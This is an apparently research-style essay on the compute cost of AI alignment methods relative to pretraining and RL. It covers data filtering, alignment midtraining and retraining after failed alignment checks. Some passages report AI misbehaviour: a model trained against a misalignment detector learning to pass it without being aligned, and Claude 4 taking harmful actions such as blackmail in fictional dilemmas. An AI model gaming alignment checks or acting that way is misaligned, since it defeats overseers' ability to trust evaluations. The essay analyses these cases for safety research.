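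Neither they nor Leike concludes that two alignment methods differ little in total cost, though this follows from the same numbers. Hubinger couldn't easily have concluded it in 2020, since his verdicts compare whole training processes and don't assume that the proposals share a pretrained model.

Kokotajlo came close to the formula in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, before InstructGPT existed. One of his two plans, retraining a finished system for a safety scheme, costs P + A_i. The danger he saw in this plan was that the finished system would already have goals of its own. An update in the comments, written after large language models had become common, says that pretrained models have mostly turned out not to be agents. If that is right, much of the danger goes away, but the update doesn't cover an agent that developers have already trained with a lot of capability RL, which is closer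 to the system Kokotajlo had in mind.

### The sunk-cost objection

Once a base model exists, the compute used to train it can't be recovered. A team that already has GPT-3 and is choosing between fine-tuning and RL needs another 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning or 60 for RL. The 3,640 used for pretraining are gone either way, so they shouldn't affect the choice. For this team, RL takes twelve times as much compute as fine-tuning, and describing the difference as 1.5% of the pretraining compute only makes it sound smaller.

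The objection is correct, and it applies to many real decisions. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without having it generate new ones, so it avoids much of the work of RL. *Large Language Models* reports win rates of about 61% for this method and about 57% for RL, with GPT-4 as the judge. If OpenAI had replaced its whole RL run with a method that needed no compute, it would have saved 60 of 3,700 units, or 1.6%, which is a negligible share of the budget for GPT-3. But for a university group with a downloaded base model and a few chips, avoiding RL could decide whether the project is possible.

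The difference A_i − A_j, here 55 petaflop/s-days, is the same before and after pretraining. Only the amount that people compare it with changes. A company that has just spent 3,640 petaflop/s-days on a base model can probably find another 55, particularly if they make the product much better, but a group that never paid for the base model may not be able to.

### Many models from one base

A developer can also use one base model for several finished models. If N models share it, each model's share of the pretraining compute is P/N, and the alignment method accounts for a larger part of each model's total. The table applies this to the InstructGPT figures, in petaflop/s-days.

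| How the team counts pretraining | Total with fine-tuning | Total with RL | How much more RL costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model bears all of it | 3,644.9 | 3,700 | 1.5% |
| 10 models share it | 368.9 | 424 | 15% |
| 100 models share it | 41.3 | 96.4 | 133% |
| Sunk, or paid by someone else | 4.9 | 60 | About 12 times as much |

A developer who makes ten models from one base runs pretraining once and the alignment method ten times. Ten RL runs would use 551 more petaflop/s-days of compute than ten fine-tuning runs, whether or not pretraining is counted.

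OpenAI seems to have reused a pretrained model on this scale. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) state that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. They also say that for 18 months, all the improvement in OpenAI's models came from post-training and more RL. If so, at least four models shared that base, counting GPT-4o itself. With four models, the gap between the two InstructGPT methods would be 6%. The gap between two methods on GPT-4o could be quite different, since OpenAI's post-training had changed a great deal by then.

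Other companies may have reused their bases less. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs over the same period, and that OpenAI has since fixed the problems that held back its pretraining. A company that pretrains a new base for every major release is near the top of the table, above one that keeps the same base for years.

The table assumes that developers pay the full cost of the alignment method again for each model, but they can reuse parts of that too. Divide A_i into a one-time cost F_i, for things like software and data, and a cost V_i that recurs with every model. The total for N models is then

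P + F_i + N × V_i

Only the last term grows with the number of models. Reusing the base would widen the relative gap between two methods if they differed in the compute needed for each run, but not if they differed only in their one-time costs.

Some of InstructGPT's training costs were shared across models, and others recurred for each model. OpenAI trained versions in three sizes and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, so the rankings used to train it served all three. OpenAI still had to run the RL again for each model. Leike says that the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, but that OpenAI could later produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

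Training environments also have a one-time cost. Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies pay about $20,000 each for imitation websites where models practise using a computer, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A hundred would cost $2 million, but the company can reuse them for later models. It also keeps records of earlier attempts and uses them in later training.

This affects RL with transparency tools, the 2020 proposal that calls for an elaborate simulated world. Its developers could build that world once and use it for every later model, so a high construction cost needn't rule the proposal out. But they would have to run the world again for each model, because RL learns from what the current model does. If the world were slow to run, it would add to the cost of training every model, and it would be a larger share of that cost when the models share a pretrained base.

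### Which comparison fits a test about keeping a lead?

The result of Hubinger's test depends on the size of a team's lead, which none of the percentages in the table includes.

Suppose two rivals each have to pretrain a base of about the same cost. One then uses a safe method that costs A_i, and the other uses a cheaper method that costs A_j. The cost of pretraining cancels out, since both have to pay it. The safe team uses up A_i − A_j of its lead, and if its lead is worth L in the same units, it stays ahead as long as

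A_i − A_j < L

This condition includes neither the twelvefold ratio nor the 1.5%, but the 1.5% is still the better guide, because a lead in building large models is usually a lead in the whole process, including pretraining. If the leading team is ahead by a tenth of a GPT-3 pretraining run, L is 364 petaflop/s-days, and choosing RL over fine-tuning uses up 15% of it. If pretraining took 100 days, the extra RL would take about a day and a half on the same chips at the same efficiency, and perhaps a few days in practice, since chips usually run less efficiently in RL. Measured in time, both InstructGPT methods meet the condition easily unless the lead is only a few days.

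A rival's post-training cost, A_j, isn't zero even if the rival cares nothing about safety. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of a similar size, so such a rival would still need some post-training to have a product. The lead has to cover only what the safe method adds to that post-training.

Reusing a base model changes the race between the teams because, if neither will pretrain again soon, the next release depends entirely on post-training, and the lead may be only a few weeks of that work. The safe team also spends the extra day and a half at every release, which adds up to fifteen days over ten releases unless it can do some of the work in parallel.

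The comparison changes most when a rival doesn't have to pretrain its own base model. Suppose the leading team spends 3,640 units on pretraining and someone releases an equally good base model for anyone to download. The rival can skip pretraining, and the leader's head start shrinks to whatever post-training it has already done. Kourabi and Patel note that companies like Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can already post-train competitive models of their own without a large lab's resources. Against a rival that starts from the released model, a leader with only 50 units of post-training done would lose its whole lead by choosing the method that takes 55 more units.

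## Which proposals cannot start from the same pretrained model?

Pretraining can be left out of a cost comparison only if both methods can start from the same pretrained model. Hubinger doesn't say what kind of model most of the eleven proposals start from, so the table below is based on what each proposal requires.

| Proposal | Could it start from an ordinary base model? |
|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Yes. A model that predicts human text is already partway to imitating a person. |
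| Narrow reward modelling, debate | Yes. InstructGPT combined a base model with reward modelling, and debaters need language before they can argue. |
| The five proposals with relaxed adversarial training | Yes, unless the oversight has to cover pretraining |
| RL with transparency tools | Perhaps, though Hubinger describes an agent that learns in a simulated world |
| Microscope AI | Yes. The base model is most of what it needs. |
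| STEM AI | No |

### The doubtful cases

STEM AI must not model people in detail, but an ordinary base model learns by predicting what people write, and fine-tuning it on mathematics wouldn't remove what it has learned about them. STEM AI therefore needs its own corpus and pretraining run, which could cost less than P because there is less technical text than general text. But Hubinger points out that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't help with alignment research, because that research requires thinking about people. A team that wanted such help would have to pretrain a general model as well.

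Making the corpus would also be hard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests how thoroughly developers can remove one subject, medicine, from the training text. Removing individual tokens made the largest models predict medical text as badly as if they had trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a 30-fold cut in compute. Other abilities hardly changed, except for a slight loss in biology, which borders on medicine. People are much harder to isolate, because they come up in almost every kind of writing, including word problems in maths textbooks.

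It is less clear whether RL with transparency tools can start from the same pretrained model. The proposal doesn't rule out starting with a language model, and Hubinger even suggests rewarding the agent for following human instructions, which would be much easier for a model that can read. But the proposal relies on the environment to produce honesty and cooperation, and a base model has already learned habits from human text, some of them dishonest. A developer who starts from scratch for that reason pays for a long simulation instead of pretraining, so the pretraining cost P no longer cancels out of the comparison.

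Relaxed adversarial training is supposed to push a model away from deception "during the entirety of training". Taken literally, that includes pretraining, so none of the five proposals that use the method could start from an ordinary base model. But the overseer relies on the model's help, which the model can't provide early in pretraining. Starting oversight once the model can answer questions is more practical, and it lets the developer use a shared base. If that turned out to be too late to prevent deception, the developer would also have to pay for oversight during pretraining, a cost that a rival who didn't care about deception would avoid.

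Microscope AI is the proposal best suited to starting from a shared pretrained model. Developers could run its safety check on copies saved during ordinary pretraining, so almost all the extra work is in figuring out what the model has learned. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reports that Olah imagines translating a network into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, and producing it might mean inspecting every neuron. A count of training FLOP would leave out nearly all of that work. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, although a group with a strong lead might be able to rely on them for quite some time.

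### Changing what the base model learns

Some newer safety methods change the pretraining text. They add little to the cost of a pretraining run that is already planned, but applying them to a finished base model can require pretraining again.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pretraining corpus, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to remove. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. With both filters applied throughout, the average score on two tests of the unwanted knowledge fell from 40% to about 31%, and general knowledge didn't decline.

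The filtered models also resisted being taught the material afterwards, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

The most compute-intensive version of filtering added 0.83% to the training run's FLOP, but its share of chip time may be larger. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours if all of them were reserved throughout. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put a training run of the same size at about 20,000 GPU-hours in *Alignment Pretraining*, so filtering would add 14%. Even so, a developer can filter a corpus once and use it for many models. A developer who has already pretrained on unfiltered text needs much more compute, because they have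 to pretrain again.

A developer might also want one version of a model for the public and another that retains the biology knowledge for approved researchers. Filtering would require two pretraining runs. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* instead isolates that knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off.

Confining knowledge to removable parameters can take much more compute if it makes training less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares several ways to do it. With an older technique called gradient routing, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data that had completed 20% of its training. At that rate, pretraining two separate models would take less compute. The paper's own method does better.

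*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to start from an existing model without a second pretraining run. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a few designated experts, which developers can later remove. Training on general text updates the other experts while the designated ones are switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the other experts fades. The parameters that all tokens share stay fixed.

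Tice and colleagues added text instead of removing it. They had other models write millions of documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. In a test that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the base model's share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. It fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions that none of the documents were written for. When both models had the same post-training and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The method reduced average scores on seven capability tests by 2–4 percentage points.

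For a developer who plans ahead, this means about 1% more training text, plus the cost of writing it. The approach may also work on an existing base model. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the documents from the start. If each token took as much computing as in the main run, the extra billion would take about 40 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for a new model.

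### Can the safety data wait until the end?

If late additions work this well, developers can keep sharing a pretrained model and add safety data to suit each method. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea. The researchers added a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, in which they trained models on documents about the developer's rules for the model's behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents described different rules.

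But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a large advantage in starting early. They had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging them against a written set of values. The comments lengthened the training text by only 0.55%, though writing them also took compute. Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained on them only at the end. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 19 points for one with 3 billion that had trained on five times as much text. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

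The tests may explain why Tice and colleagues found a gap of only two points. They wrote documents to match most of their questions, while the training never targeted the dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used. Size alone can't explain the small gap, since Tice and colleagues' models were larger and trained on a similar amount of text.

Minder and colleagues also found that the better choices in moral dilemmas depended on post-training in the same first-person style. Much of the benefit disappeared with ordinary post-training. A base model made this way is therefore more useful for some alignment methods than for others, and a developer who switches methods may lose some of the safety data's benefit.

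The effects of late additions can also be fragile. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues before RL on mathematics and code. The documents made a difference on the original questions but had no significant benefit on average in tests where the model had to act over several steps. In most of the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs worked about as well as documents about good ones.

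Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%. Adding this kind of training late takes little compute, but a few bad examples in the later fine-tuning can undo its effect.

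### What a failed check costs

Even if the safety data has to go in early, it adds only about 1% to the cost of pretraining, provided the resulting model is safe. Otherwise the team has to train again (Olah's "mulligan").

If each attempt passes inspection with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average. When post-training causes the failures, the developer can keep the base model and repeat only the alignment method, so the expected total cost is P + A/p. When the base model causes them, the developer has to repeat everything, and the expected total cost is (P + A)/p. The table shows these costs for P = 100 and A = 5.

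| Chance of passing | Repeat post-training only | Repeat pretraining too |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 105.6 | 116.7 |
| 50% | 110 | 210 |
| 10% | 150 | 1,050 |

A method that always passes but costs 10 units, twice as much as the method in the middle row, has a total cost of 110. The middle-row method also totals 110 if only post-training needs repeating, but 210 if the fault is in the base model. The chance of passing can therefore matter far more than the cost of the method itself.

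For small models, pretraining can be an even larger share of training compute. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that pretraining a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 32 H100s six or seven days (about 5,000 GPU-hours), while fine-tuning took four H100s four hours (16 GPU-hours). If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, the expected total is about 5,000 GPU-hours when the developer can reuse the pretrained model, and about 10,000 when each new attempt requires pretraining again.

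Which formula applies depends on what the check finds. If an open model knows too much about biological weapons, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the fault is in the base model, because anyone can quickly undo a post-training fix. It is harder to tell whether bad values come from the base model or from post-training. When Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60%, the models' choices in moral dilemmas barely changed, which suggests that the base model is again the source. But those models were small and were not trained with RL.

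Catching the fault earlier would save money. Olah hoped developers would audit continually as they build more capable systems, not just once before release. If an audit halfway through pretraining found that the base was faulty, each failure would cost 50 units instead of 105. With a 50% chance of passing, the expected total cost would fall from 210 units to 155.

Developers can also try to repair a model that fails. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including a tendency to take harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic has since used this behaviour as a case study of how well different kinds of safety training generalise. A repair requires only some extra post-training, but training the model on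 the check it failed brings back the risk of overfitting to that check.

### Are the attempts independent?

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of why developers might prefer to start again. Suppose that only 10% of ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one, and that a test for alignment is right 90% of the time. If developers discard every model that fails and try another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned. If they train a model to pass the test, it will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned, and the chance that it is aligned stays at 10%.

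The better odds cost more because only 18% of the models pass, which means developers need 5.6 attempts on average. With P = 100 and A = 5, that comes to about 128 units if they can keep the base and 583 if they can't. Training against the test might cost only 105, but it gives a one-in-ten chance of an aligned model. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, similarly argues that the checks developers keep out of training determine both how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

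A commenter on the original post objected that the attempts wouldn't be independent. Alignment might be easy, so that many ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and the chance of passing is 80% in the easy case and 20% in the hard one. The first attempt still has a 50% chance, but the average number of attempts rises from 2 to 3.1 because the hard case takes so many. The expected cost rises from 110 to 116 if the base is sound, and from 210 to 328 if it isn't. After one failure, the chance that the next attempt passes falls to 32%.

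Repeating the procedure with a different random seed may not help much either. Tice and colleagues cite research that found language-model training surprisingly stable across seeds. Developers would need to change something, and their chances could improve if they learn from each failure.

Attempts that start from the same base model share its faults. Suppose a base has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each round of post-training has a 50% chance of passing; if it is faulty, no round will ever pass. After three failures, the chance that the base is sound falls to 11%. Another round is still worth trying, because it costs only 5 units and a new base costs 100. If every new base has the same odds, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to give up on a base after five failures, for an expected total of about 242 units.

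## How much of the training bill now goes to reinforcement learning?

In the examples of failed checks, an alignment method was assumed to use 5 units of compute for every 100 units of pretraining. InstructGPT's RL used less, 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. But in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model trained with RL to work through hard problems before answering. Since then developers have trained their base models with much more RL, most of it capability RL that their competitors also have to do.

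It's hard to say how much more of the training bill now goes to reinforcement learning (RL), because companies rarely publish the numbers and the estimates measure different things. "RL's share" can mean its share of the compute used for one model's final training, of all the compute a company uses for research, or of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.

A company might use 100 units of compute in a year, 50 to serve users and 50 for research. The final training of its released models takes 5 of the research units, half of them for RL. If it also uses 30 research units for RL experiments, RL makes up 50% of final training, 65% of research compute and 32.5% of all compute. All three percentages are correct, but only the first is RL's share of the compute needed to train the released models once.

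### One model's final training

When OpenAI launched o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart that plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On that chart, the finished o3 had ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, argues that the chart almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning compute, because the first version of o1 shown scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total would be unlikely to score that high.

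If o1 and o3 share a base model, as Kourabi and Patel report, the ratio of RL to pretraining also rose tenfold, for example from 2% to 20%. But OpenAI hasn't published the ratio for o1, so we can't calculate o3's ratio from the chart.

Epoch AI looked at models from companies other than OpenAI to gauge how much compute goes to reinforcement learning (RL). The most useful was DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as OpenAI's o1. Epoch had earlier estimated that R1's RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate about 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

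*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives a much lower figure. Citing DeepSeek's own paper, it puts the RL for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on examples, and used it to prepare the training of R1.

The two figures are for different models, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the usual 16-bit precision, 100,000 hours on one of DeepSeek's chips can't produce more than about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even at full speed, and RL runs far below full speed. R1's RL would have had to be many times larger than R1-Zero's to reach 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 3.75% deserves more weight because it is based on chip time DeepSeek reported, although it leaves out R1's later stages.

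Two other models in Epoch AI's comparison used even less RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 GPU-hours for RL, under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 steps of RL, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. At a guess of 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 460 million tokens, or under 0.01% of pretraining.

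But before the RL, the developers of both models fine-tuned them on worked solutions, many of them generated by other reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia's model and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's). DeepSeek and OpenAI had already paid for the RL that trained those models. RL's low share of one model's training bill therefore doesn't show that the model's abilities were cheap to develop.

The figures have risen since. DeepSeek reportedly spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training V3.2, a later model. Khatri and colleagues say that xAI increased RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 by about as much as OpenAI did from o1 to o3. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute for RL than for pretraining its base model. Cursor had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same base, so the earlier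 RL must already have used more than 5% of the pretraining compute.

| Model | RL compared with pretraining | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | Compute, including some continued pretraining | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | FLOP estimated from chip time | Epoch AI |
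| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Chip time | Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Estimated FLOP | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost of all post-training | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Compute | Digital Applied |

These figures are relative to pretraining compute, not total compute. If RL uses 20% as much compute as pretraining, it accounts for about 17% of the combined total, and if it uses the same amount, it accounts for half.

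The models in the table differ in size and purpose, so the figures show a range more than a trend. Composer 1.5 is a specialised product, and a company that doesn't sell a general model has less reason to spend heavily on pretraining. Still, the highest figure is more than 60 times InstructGPT's, so we can no longer assume that pretraining dominates every model's training.

It is also becoming less clear what to count as part of a model's final training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that several developers adopted in 2026, in which they train specialist models from a common starting point, each with its own RL, and then distil them all into one final model. The total should include the specialists' RL, because the final model couldn't exist without it. Counting only the distillation would make post-training look small.

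### Why a FLOP of RL costs more

RL's share of training FLOP understates its share of the cost, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In RL, the model has to generate text, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip therefore has to fetch the parameters again for every new token and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

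Generating many rollouts at once helps because each fetch then serves all of them. But the chip must also store intermediate results for every token generated so far, so fewer rollouts fit in memory together as they get longer.

Denain and Wu mainly assume that RL runs at 5–20% of peak speed, against 15–35% for pretraining, but they give 1–10% for RL in their appendix. If the geometric mean of each range's endpoints is typical, pretraining runs at about 23% of peak, and RL runs at 10% using the main range or about 3% using the appendix's. At the same hourly price, a FLOP of RL then costs 2.3 or 7.2 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining. The table shows how this changes RL's share of the money spent on a final run.

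| RL FLOP compared with pretraining FLOP | Share of cost if prices per FLOP are equal | If an RL FLOP costs 2.3 times as much | If it costs 7.2 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| 20% | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 88% |

Under the least favourable assumption, RL can take most of the money while doing only a fifth as many operations as pretraining. But this correction applies only to figures in FLOP, because a figure in chip time, such as R1-Zero's 3.75%, already includes the time chips spend waiting. If R1-Zero's RL ran at 10% of peak, it did only about 1% as many operations as pretraining.

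Developers can also reduce the time chips spend idle. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways to divide the work between chips that generate rollouts and chips that update the model. In the more common arrangement, the generators finish a whole batch before the updates begin. In the other, they generate rollouts continuously and switch to the new parameters as soon as an update is ready, even partway through a rollout. Both reached similar final scores, but the continuous arrangement used much less compute because fewer chips sat idle. The price of an RL FLOP therefore depends on engineering, and two companies may pay quite different amounts for the same training.

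### Research compute

Final training runs took about 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate the share for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, at 12.3% and 22.6%. Their figures include both pretraining and post-training, and count a shared base model only once.

The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to disclose their research spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai had spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later. The comparison is least certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its training cost comes from a single video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without video models, the released models' share of MiniMax's research spending falls to about 12%.

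These figures don't give RL's share of research compute, because the estimates don't divide the other 77–90% by type of training. Even if every final run had been entirely RL, those runs would have used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Any larger share for RL would have to come from experiments, unreleased models and the production of training data, which are separate costs.

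### All compute, including serving users

The largest figures for RL are shares of all the computing a company does, not just training. Lambert, who runs the research organisation Trillium Labs, showed a SemiAnalysis chart of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and RL together rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates.

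Lambert says post-training now takes most of a frontier lab's compute. That is a fair reading of the chart, but it doesn't mean that a given model's training uses eight times as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If final runs still take 10–23% of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated, and research compute is the 62% of the total that goes to pretraining and post-training, then final runs take 6–14% of all compute. At least 41 of the 55 percentage points must then be RL and post-training outside the final runs. Alternatively, final runs may have become a much larger share of research compute since 2024.

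Pretraining may have grown in absolute terms even though its share fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If total compute grew that much over the period of the chart, pretraining's 7% of the later total would be about 1.7 times its 67% of the earlier one, and post-training and RL would have grown about 180-fold. The capacity figures stop a year before the chart does and cover only one of the two companies, so the real growth was probably larger.

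The chart is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's conclusion, based on reported figures, that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The chart leaves 28% of compute for everything other than training in early 2024, and 38% in late 2026. Anthropic may divide its compute differently from OpenAI, and the two analyses may define their categories differently. RL makes compute harder to classify because most of its work is generating text, which is also how models serve customers.

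Lambert argues that RL at large companies takes more compute than smaller experiments would suggest because rollouts are longer, many tasks without a checkable answer need a language model as the grader, and tasks can take hours. Microsoft AI measured a million rollouts from one day of a production run and found a median length of 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 minutes for maths and science, and 34 minutes for competitive programming. Software engineering tasks took 93 minutes, with 249 rounds of action and response.

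Lambert thinks rollouts of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens each. Even at one million tokens each, sixteen attempts at a single problem would take as much compute as pretraining on about 21 million tokens, counting eight operations per parameter for each rollout token and six for each pretraining token. A rollout's duration isn't a direct measure of its compute, because some of the time goes to running software and waiting for results.

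### What Anthropic has disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, to limit themselves. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

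Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing a post by Anthropic co-founder Kaplan, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. That is under a fifth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training, as a LessWrong user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replies there that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

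The disclosure gives a limit for those models' combined pretraining and RL compute, but not the split between the two. It is consistent with most RL compute going to something other than final runs. A million H100s at 10% of peak speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so a company with that many chips could train such a model entirely by RL and use only 13% of a quarter's compute.

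Kaplan's post also shows how much models can improve after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text and the tests used different settings. The Claude comparison avoids the first problem, but neither comparison includes the amount of compute used. Better data or a better grader could also have produced part of the gain.

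McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If that also applies to RL, a company could rely more on RL without devoting a larger share of its compute to it.

### Can the share keep rising?

RL's share rose fast partly because it started low. If RL starts at 2% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by only 18%. The next tenfold increase makes RL twice as large as pretraining and brings the total to nearly three times the original. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies total compute by seven or more.

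Epoch AI used this reasoning in 2025 to forecast a slowdown. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it couldn't grow much faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. The SemiAnalysis chart and Composer 1.5 are consistent with the first part of the forecast. Epoch AI also said growth could stop sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems or if RL on maths and code didn't carry over to other work.

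Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more pessimistic argument in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, he compares extra RL with letting a finished model reason longer on each question. Matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Developers could afford that at first, but he expects such increases to become impractical soon, so that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning when people use the model.

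Ord's evidence comes from the first generation of reasoning models, which needed a lot of RL compute for each gain in performance. That doesn't settle what RL on new kinds of tasks can add, but it gives companies a reason to stop increasing RL's share before it reaches 100%.

Pretraining has also begun to improve faster. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, although measured capabilities haven't sped up to match. This shows that companies are still trying to improve their models through pretraining, but not that pretraining's share of spending has stopped falling, because better algorithms can lower the loss without extra compute.

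Three studies address the question more systematically. One measures how much a fixed model gains from more RL, and the other two examine how to divide a limited budget between RL and earlier training.

### Diminishing returns for a fixed model

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's score depends on the amount of RL. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

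R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% at ten times C_mid, and just under 60% at a hundred times. The last tenfold increase uses an additional 90 times C_mid and adds about three percentage points, while the first C_mid adds 20.

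The curve predicted real training runs well. For the largest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the model's later scores stayed close to the prediction. They did the same with a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the first 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000.

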